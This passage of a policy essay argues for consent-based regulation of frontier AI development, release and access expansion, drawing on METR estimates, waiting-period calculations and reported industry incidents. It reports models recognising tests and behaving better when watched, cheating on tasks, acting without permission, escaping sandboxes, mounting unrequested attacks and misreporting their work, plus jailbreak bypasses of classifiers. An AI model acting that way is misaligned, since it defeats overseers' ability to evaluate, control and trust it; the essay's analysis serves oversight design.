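That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the analyst treats the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low for the coming months if AI takes over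 more of the research.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees' estimates of AI's effect are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them, the polls were informal, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

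Anthropic's own figures were lower. In a public document in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September the company's technical document on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

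Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. That is below two, as Anthropic said. But METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and it calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

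The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's document on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A regulator that examined only released models would have seen less of the acceleration, and seen it later.

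Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a reply quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect confidential material. thezvi argues that Congress should demand the full report.

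Measurements this uncertain may not show whether a developer has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer had to stop once AI-driven research doubled its rate of progress. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, neither the developer nor the regulator could prove which side of the line it was on, so the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. Anthropic has faced a similar uncertainty over the early-warning threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A consent rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, which could not use the model for AI research until it had better evidence.

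### The 14-day rule and the proposed speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would keep each new model that advances the frontier out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). He concedes that two weeks is short, but argues that the wait prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the new model. He may lengthen the period later.

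The rule exempts safety work. As worded, it also lets the developer use the model for ordinary software and continue capability research with older models. It sets no waiting period for a model that does not advance the frontier.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the plan in detail, gives the period as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could increase substantially. During that time, developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

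Those exceptions would be hard to police. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Software that speeds up a safety experiment may speed up training too. AI Futures Project notes, about a different scheme, that auditors would have to be able to tell which uses of AI were automating AI research. Whoever enforces a waiting period would need to be able to do the same. A developer could help by recording each task given to a new model during the wait and blocking access to the main training code unless a named person approved an exception.

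Some critics oppose these rules, and others want stricter ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules for frontier companies would entrench the largest ones. Hot Air adds that the rules would not bind Chinese developers. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

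### How much a wait slows the loop

If a developer takes T days to build one generation of a model, and must then wait w days before using it to help build the next, each generation takes T + w days. Development therefore runs at T/(T + w) of its former speed. With T = 120, a 14-day wait reduces the speed to about 90 per cent of what it was, a 60-day wait to 67 per cent, and a 90-day wait to 57 per cent.

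The same wait slows the loop proportionally more as the loop gets faster. If T fell to 60 days, a 60-day wait would halve the loop's speed. However good the models became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most about 26.

These figures assume that research stops during the wait, but in practice it continues with the previous model. Let s be the speed of research with the previous model, as a fraction of its speed with the new one. During a wait of w days, researchers do work that would have taken sw days with the new model. Each generation therefore takes T + (1 − s)w days, and the loop runs at T/(T + (1 − s)w) of its former speed.

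METR's estimates allow a rough guess at s. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, and would be only 1.2 times the old rate without the added help from AI, removing all of that help would cut the speed to 60 per cent of its current level. A waiting period removes only the newest model, so s is probably higher than 0.6 at present. The table uses 0.6, so it probably overstates the effect of the wait.

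| Wait | Speed if research stops (T = 120) | Speed if research continues at 60 per cent (T = 120) | Speed if research stops (T = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 96% | 81% |
| 60 days | 67% | 83% | 50% |
| 90 days | 57% | 77% | 40% |

Anthropic's own rule may therefore slow its research by only a few per cent. It would slow research more if a new model were a far better researcher than the last, because the developer would lose more by waiting to use it. A waiting period would thus slow the loop most when the loop is most dangerous, as Amodei intends.

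The calculation leaves out several other things. T may shrink from one generation to the next, so a fixed wait would slow an accelerating loop without stopping the acceleration. A developer could also save work that doesn't need the new model, such as preparing data, and do it during the wait. Or it could make each model slightly too weak to count as "significantly more capable", much as a nuclear operator could split a large modification into small ones.

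Generations also overlap. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models roughly one to two months apart, so a 60-day wait for one model could still be running when the next was complete. Each model might then help build the one after next, and the formula would no longer describe the loop. The formula also doesn't measure what people learn during the wait, which is the main reason for having one.

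### Timer or hold point?

Anthropic's 14-day rule only requires the company to wait. After 14 days, the company may use the model for capability research whatever its tests have found, unless another rule prevents it.

Amodei's legal version is also a timer, though an agency could extend it. If the agency could only change the number of days for everybody, the rule would still be a timer. If it could extend the wait for one model because the evidence was poor, the rule would resemble a hold point. Even then, the developer could proceed when the time ran out unless the agency acted, whereas at a hold point it would have to wait until the agency released it.

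Amodei's own comparison with a control rod points to what a 60-day wait lacks. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and operators move them further in or out according to their instruments. The wait is the same length whether the readings are safe or dangerous.

Other parts of his plan do depend on evidence. Developers would have to assess the risks before internal deployment, and the government could block deployment after a defined administrative process. An agency would also set capability thresholds with safety requirements, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements. As with training, this would be a hold point only if developers had to wait for the agency's decision, and the timer would then be in addition to it.

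Missouri's rule for culverts combines a minimum delay with an inspection that the pipe must then pass. The law could similarly forbid an AI developer to use a new model in capability research before day 60, and also require consent for that use. The developer could run the limited-staff and wider-staff trials during those 60 days, which would give it most of the evidence it needed for consent. If the trials went badly on day 50, the developer would have no reason to expect consent on day 60.

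## What would it have to show before releasing a model to the public?

Before release, a developer has a finished model to test and, if the earlier hold points worked, several weeks of records of its own staff using it. Employees seldom try to make their company's model help with a crime, but a few of a million customers will, and they can keep trying. To get consent to release, the developer would therefore have to show how well its safeguards work against people trying to defeat them, as well as how the model behaves in ordinary use.

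### The evidence usually proposed

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's legislative proposals, lists four dangers that developers should test for. The table gives a typical test for each.

| Danger | Typical test | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model looks for flaws in real software or attacks a simulated network | Better tools or more attempts might have raised the score |
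| Biological weapons | Experts grade its help with difficult steps, or novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without it | The stand-in may be harder than the real task |
| Loss of control | The model does long tasks that give it chances to exceed its permissions or hide what it did | It may recognise the test |
| Automated AI research | Evaluators compare its work on research problems with that of human researchers | Short tasks that are easy to check leave out much of research |

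Evaluators first test a model with its safeguards off, to find out what it could do for somebody who got past them, and then turn the safeguards on and try to get past them. AISI ran the first kind of test on GPT-6 Astra, using a simulation that gave the model chances to mount a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, a pre-release version completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

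An average success rate is a poor measure of a safeguard, because an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. With a filter that stops 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. Closing the account at the first blocked request would cut the 64 per cent chance to 5 per cent, if the attacker couldn't open another account. A regulator should therefore ask for results from people who had days to work on the safeguards, and for evidence of how quickly the developer closes accounts.

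Independent replication means that a second team repeats the important tests, preferably with questions the developer has never seen. It catches errors, whether honest or dishonest, such as using a test whose answers were in the training data. Under a hold point, the regulator would need the results before the release. AISI's findings on Astra became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling the model out, though OpenAI may well have known them earlier.

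Finally, the developer would need a plan for noticing trouble after release and withdrawing the model. Such a plan is easy to write, so a regulator would want to see it rehearsed. OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot, shows how long a real response can take. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had aimed for about an hour in total for serious alerts. Stopping a training run is also simpler than withdrawing a product, since no hospital or bank depends on the run.

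### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes how a law might require much of this evidence. The law would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a very large model while earning $300 million and spending $800 million would be exempt, although its model could be just as dangerous. Few companies could train frontier models while staying below both financial limits, so this gap is probably small for now. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capability.

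Covered developers would have to test for the four dangers and publish the results. They would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, whenever they generally released a model materially more capable than their earlier ones in any of the four areas. They would also have to publish one when releasing a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. Every six months they would publish a risk report on all their models, including any substantially riskier ones used only internally. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

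Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying where it disagreed and whether the redactions hid anything important. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

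Anthropic is less definite about the power to stop a release, and offers a range of options. In one of them, the agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

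The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

This gives the agency only the power to issue directions. The system card comes out with the model, and the evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, so customers could be using a new model for months before any outsider publishes a view of it. Under a consent rule, the developer would have to give the agency the same documents before releasing the model.

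Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency that do not apply to ONR. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent dangers. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so if a qualified evaluator had enough time and judged a model acceptable, the agency could not act even if its own scientists disagreed. That would protect a developer from a politically hostile agency, which is a serious worry when one decision can change a company's value by billions. It would also make the choice of evaluator the most important decision in the system.

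By November Amodei had gone further, calling for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Under his proposal, regulators could block commercial releases as well as training and internal use. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the aim but doubts that a legal duty to test would change much unless bad results have consequences, because the big developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

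His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety document to comply with California law and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February to July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a young field, but it also allows a developer to change its standard to suit a model shortly before release, which a power of approval like ONR's would prevent.

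### Aircraft certification and nuclear consent

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei argues that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that government should block or reverse a release that falls short. His main model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though he also compares his proposal with the regulation of cars and drugs.

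Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the FAA that the design meets published standards, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. The FAA then certifies the type. If a dangerous fault appears later, it can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. Releasing an AI model is similar in one important way, because a fault in the model reaches all its customers at once.

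But Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft certification suggests. The FAA must certify an aircraft before it enters commercial service, whereas the framework would let a company release a model before the agency had reviewed it. The FAA also has detailed standards, built up over decades of accidents and investigations. An AI agency would start with the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and have to work out what it meant for each kind of test.

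Nuclear consent differs from both because it controls the steps on the way to the finished product. Certification suits a machine that does most of its harm in service. Aircraft manufacturers do fly uncertified prototypes, but these carry a test crew and can't be copied over the internet. AI models have already harmed outsiders during testing. A regulator using the nuclear method would also divide the release into stages, as the French regulator did when it held the Flamanville 3 reactor at 25 per cent of full power.

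Amodei accepts that aircraft may soon be the wrong comparison. He writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that people could make into weapons, and that governments might then need stronger measures. In June he preferred not to go further than the evidence supported, but his November plan included controls on training and internal use, which moved some way towards the nuclear approach.

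### Can the tests bear this weight?

Unlike an aeroplane, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer, so even a long series of clean results is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests for unauthorised actions and sees none. The upper limit on the true rate is then about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 500 of these runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 500 are informative, and the limit rises to 0.6 per cent. If it recognised 900, the limit rises to 3 per cent.

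Evaluators can't tell exactly how many tests a model has recognised. They can count the cases where it writes in its reasoning that a task looks artificial, but it may also recognise a test without writing that down. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on the model's monitorability, or how much its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI reports that monitorability has fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognise a test than it would have been for an earlier model.

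A model's test results can also depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changes greatly depending on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model gets the right result on 80 of 100 tasks but cheats on 30 of those 80, say by finding the expected answers in a file. It scores 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 71 per cent (50 out of 70) if the evaluator discards those attempts.

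None of the three scores is correct for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants honest work, but it could badly mislead a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that took a short cut might also have been able to do the task properly. The 30 cheating attempts are also evidence about loss of control, which an average score does not show.

These weaknesses mostly make passed tests less reliable as evidence. A model that steals a password in a test has shown that it can and sometimes will do so, whereas a model that leaves the password alone may be honest, incapable or aware that it is being tested. Pre-release tests therefore give a regulator better grounds for refusing consent than for granting it. An agency would be wrong to approve a model's release on the basis of a single passed test, and critics of approval regulation are right to expect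 that it would sometimes face pressure to do so.

At a hold point, the regulator can instead demand a safety margin. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and better tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points after release. The regulator could require full safeguards from 45 per cent upwards. If the score depends on how the evaluator treats cheating, the regulator could use the highest score.

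A regulator can also ask for several kinds of evidence, but they have to fail for different reasons. Suppose three tests each miss one dangerous model in five. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the same model only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if one dangerous model in ten recognises every test and behaves well throughout, and each test still independently misses one in five of the rest, all three tests miss about 10.7 per cent of dangerous models. Adding a fourth test of the same sort would barely reduce that.

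The company could add to this evidence with records of the model's real work inside the company, an examination of what its training rewarded, or research into its internal activity. A model is less likely to pass all of these checks just by behaving well when it suspects a test. The company would then test the forecast by releasing the model to a small group of customers before the general public.

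But once a model has crossed the danger level, as Astra has in cybersecurity, it has no margin left on ability, and the whole case depends on its safeguards and behavior. Nobody can set a margin for a danger that no test covers. For the most capable models, several kinds of evidence can reduce the uncertainty, but a regulator would still be consenting with much less assurance than ONR usually has.

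### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, because internal tests had found that the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

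In some tests the model continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Mint reports that it also gave inaccurate accounts of its work, including of things it had not done. These false reports make the other failures worse, because a user who receives one has no reason to look for an unauthorised action.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and unauthorized access. If a model lacks permission to open a file it needs, a lazy model stops there, while a very persistent one may look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing the task can encourage both useful effort and unauthorized access.

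OpenAI lacked evidence that the more persistent model would still stop at the limits of its instructions, and its tests suggested it would not. The tests were useful, and the people who acted on them a few weeks before a planned launch deserve credit. But Jain's quoted remarks include neither a failure rate nor a pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell short of the standard.

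The status of the release is also unclear. Moon (2026) calls it cancelled in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, while Mint calls it paused in its headline. If there were a regulator, its records would show whether OpenAI had withdrawn its application or was still preparing more evidence. A second application should include results on tests that OpenAI had not used in retraining, since a developer can train a model to pass the tests it failed without fixing the fault. It should also report persistence and unauthorised actions together, so that improvement in one does not hide worse results in the other.

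### Anthropic's pause of general releases

Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company's main tool against misuse by customers is a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

Reports differ on how far the pause extends. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to "some" launches, whereas Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models in general. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. The pause therefore presumably applies to newer or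 more capable models.

The developer would still have to show that the classifiers stop enough misuse without blocking too much legitimate work. These aims conflict most in cybersecurity, where a defender testing a hospital's network may send the same request as a criminal planning to attack it, and a strict classifier refuses both. An application for release would therefore need to report the share of harmful requests that got through when skilled attackers could try repeatedly, and the share of harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. It would also need a limit for each, set before the developer saw the results.

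Amodei says that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months for safety, and he thinks the company lost much of a several-month lead as a result (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He writes that the new pause has also caused "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches. Anthropic has thus shown that a developer can wait for better safeguards despite such setbacks, at least for a while.

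Critics reply that nobody can check the reason for the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, observes that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough, and that its main products kept arriving on schedule. The post is mostly about the delay to training, but the objection applies equally to releases. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Anthropic agreed in October to independent evaluation by METR, which can report its findings but can't stop a release.

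*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the paused launches among the company's voluntary practices. Anthropic could bring the pause much closer to a hold point without waiting for Congress by publishing the error rates its classifiers must reach and agreeing not to release the models until METR or another outside evaluator had confirmed the results.

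## What would have to be shown before access is widened?

A released model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A developer that goes from 1,000 users to a million will probably admit some criminals. If it switches off a filter for security professionals, anyone who steals one of their passwords gets the unfiltered model too. Giving the model new tools increases the damage its mistakes can do. The evidence that supported the first release may not cover these changes, so each needs its own consent.

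A consent also has to name the version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it.

### What a small group of users can reveal

Raising a reactor's power in steps, as at Flamanville 3, works because readings at 25 per cent power come from the same machine that will later run at 80 per cent. An AI developer's early users are a poorer guide to later users, because the developer usually starts with people it trusts.

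A trial with trusted partners can show how often filters block honest work, how the model behaves on long tasks and how quickly programmers fix flaws, but it shows very little about misuse. Suppose one customer in 10,000 would try to use the model for a serious crime. A developer that picked 200 customers at random would have only a 2 per cent chance of including such a person, and vetting would lower that chance further. It would need about 30,000 unvetted customers for a 95 per cent chance. The step from trusted partners to the public is therefore the hardest to justify with records of use.

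### Project Glasswing and the refused expansion

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations that look after critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations.

In late April Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons, citing an unnamed official. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*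 (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing. The White House published no criteria for its decision.

thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had clear legal authority to refuse, though Anthropic complied. He relays an objection from the policy commentator Neil Chilson, who thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent, because arbitrary and informal decisions favour well-connected companies. The European Union was also pressing Anthropic to admit important European firms. With no published reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether the White House was worried about security or about Europe. The refusal stopped Anthropic as a hold point would, but nobody had said what evidence would end the stop.

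Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close work with the government and says that each newcomer must meet security requirements, but doesn't list them. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to choose those organisations, but it doesn't explain why 200 had become acceptable when 120 had not.

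### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, but Fable 5's classifiers pass riskier requests to an older model.

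The change was probably less sudden than the dates suggest, since Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months. But it had published no pass mark, so outsiders could not see what had changed that week. The main published evidence, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), was that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If attackers find such techniques at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as three per 1,000 hours. Members of the public might spend 10,000 hours on attacks in the first week, and at that rate they would find about 30.

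Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the safeguards, and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from their tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

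If the old safeguards were already that strong, the dispute was mainly about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes and how easily others could discover it. A regulator could write such a scale into a consent, so that a high score suspends access and a low one only requires the developer to fix the flaw. The regulator would need its own staff to do the scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

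In August Anthropic extended the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving more people direct access to it. Business customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct use. It probably does, but a list of flaws in widely used software would also help an attacker, so the developer would have to check that customers own the code they submit.

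By November Anthropic had eased the public model's restrictions too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Either more accurate filters or weaker ones would produce that drop, so before consenting, a regulator would want the results of the same attacks on both versions.

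The evidence on the model's behaviour is mixed. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which could account for some of the improvement. Records of real use would help to settle the question, and Anthropic normally keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for problems. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that some vetted security customers can continue an existing arrangement under which the company keeps none of their data, so there will be less evidence from some of the customers with the most dangerous version.

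### Astra's staged cyber access

OpenAI also began with a small group, giving Astra's full hacking abilities first to "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organisations to Fortune (2026). It said it would monitor their use and expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", a condition that nobody outside the company could check.

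In the pre-release test results that OpenAI published on 1 September, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra sometimes mounted a supply-chain attack without being asked. A model may have learned to behave well in one familiar situation and still misbehave in another, so the absence of break-in attempts in OpenAI's simulation is a weak basis for widening access.

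Evidence should improve once customers are using the model. OpenAI gave Astra a monitor that can halt a customer's task if the model appears to exceed its authority. The company could report how often the monitor halts tasks and how many of those halts were justified.

Such records go out of date quickly, though. In early November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to some customers in Daybreak Red, a separate tier for people who test defences by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI added stricter identity checks and closer monitoring, but two months of good results with Astra would still be only partial evidence about a stronger model. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with three successors between April and November.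 A regulator could require developers to limit each new model to the previous model's smallest group of users for a few weeks before offering it to all the previous model's users.

### Turning records of use into release conditions

The conditions below would apply to a developer that wants to expand access to a model with strong hacking abilities to a larger group of users. The numbers are hypothetical.

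| Evidence | What the developer reports | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Serious attempts per 10,000 users, and how many succeeded | No successful attempt in 60 days, and monitors catch 95 of 100 test accounts run secretly by inspectors |
| Safeguard failures | Attacks that get through, and honest requests that the filters block | No more successes than before on a fixed set of attacks, and blocks in fewer than 1 honest session in 100 |
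| Time to detect and correct | Hours from the first misuse to an alert, a closed account and a repaired safeguard | In 9 of 10 unannounced drills, an alert within 4 hours and a closed account within 1 more |
| Repairs elsewhere | Severe flaws reported to other organisations, and how many they have patched | Patches for 80 per cent of severe flaws reported at least 90 days ago, in a list of critical software |

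A developer can count only the misuse it notices, so a low figure may mean honest customers or poor monitoring. The inspectors' test accounts help to show which, because the inspectors know how many there are and can compare that with the number the developer notices.

The condition on repairs is the hardest to write, because the repair rate depends on what is counted. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). As of the same date, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent. After five months the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, only 0.8 per cent of everything the models had found. That rate was so low because most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Unless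 the consent specifies in advance what to count, a developer could quote whichever rate suits it.

If the last two counts are comparable, flaws reported to maintainers rose by about 950 between them, while confirmed fixes rose by about 105. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since Anthropic says maintainers repair some flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the company releases too little detail for anyone to understand the data.

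A developer also can't force other people to repair their software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Requiring every known flaw to be fixed before access is widened might therefore keep a model restricted for years, and would penalise the developer that searched hardest. Limiting the requirement to a list of critical programs would be fairer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, so a well-staffed organisation can meet a demanding target.

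### Published weights

None of this monitoring works once a developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at that point. A regulator that later withdrew its consent could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

The developer should therefore have to show that the model would be acceptable without safeguards. Evaluators would fine-tune a copy to stop it refusing requests, give it the best available tools and spend as much effort on it as a well-funded criminal group might. Its scores would have to stay below the danger level by a margin large enough to allow for several years of improvement in tools. A good record while deployed behind classifiers would count for little, because it mostly shows that the classifiers work.

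OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in steps. In February 2019 it withheld the full version because it feared misuse, then released larger and larger versions until the full one came out in November. The feared harms did not appear. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted that the staging had been particularly useful, since others could easily replicate the work. A staged release would give a regulator some evidence from the smaller versions, but a larger model may have abilities they lack.

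### How strict should the hold be?

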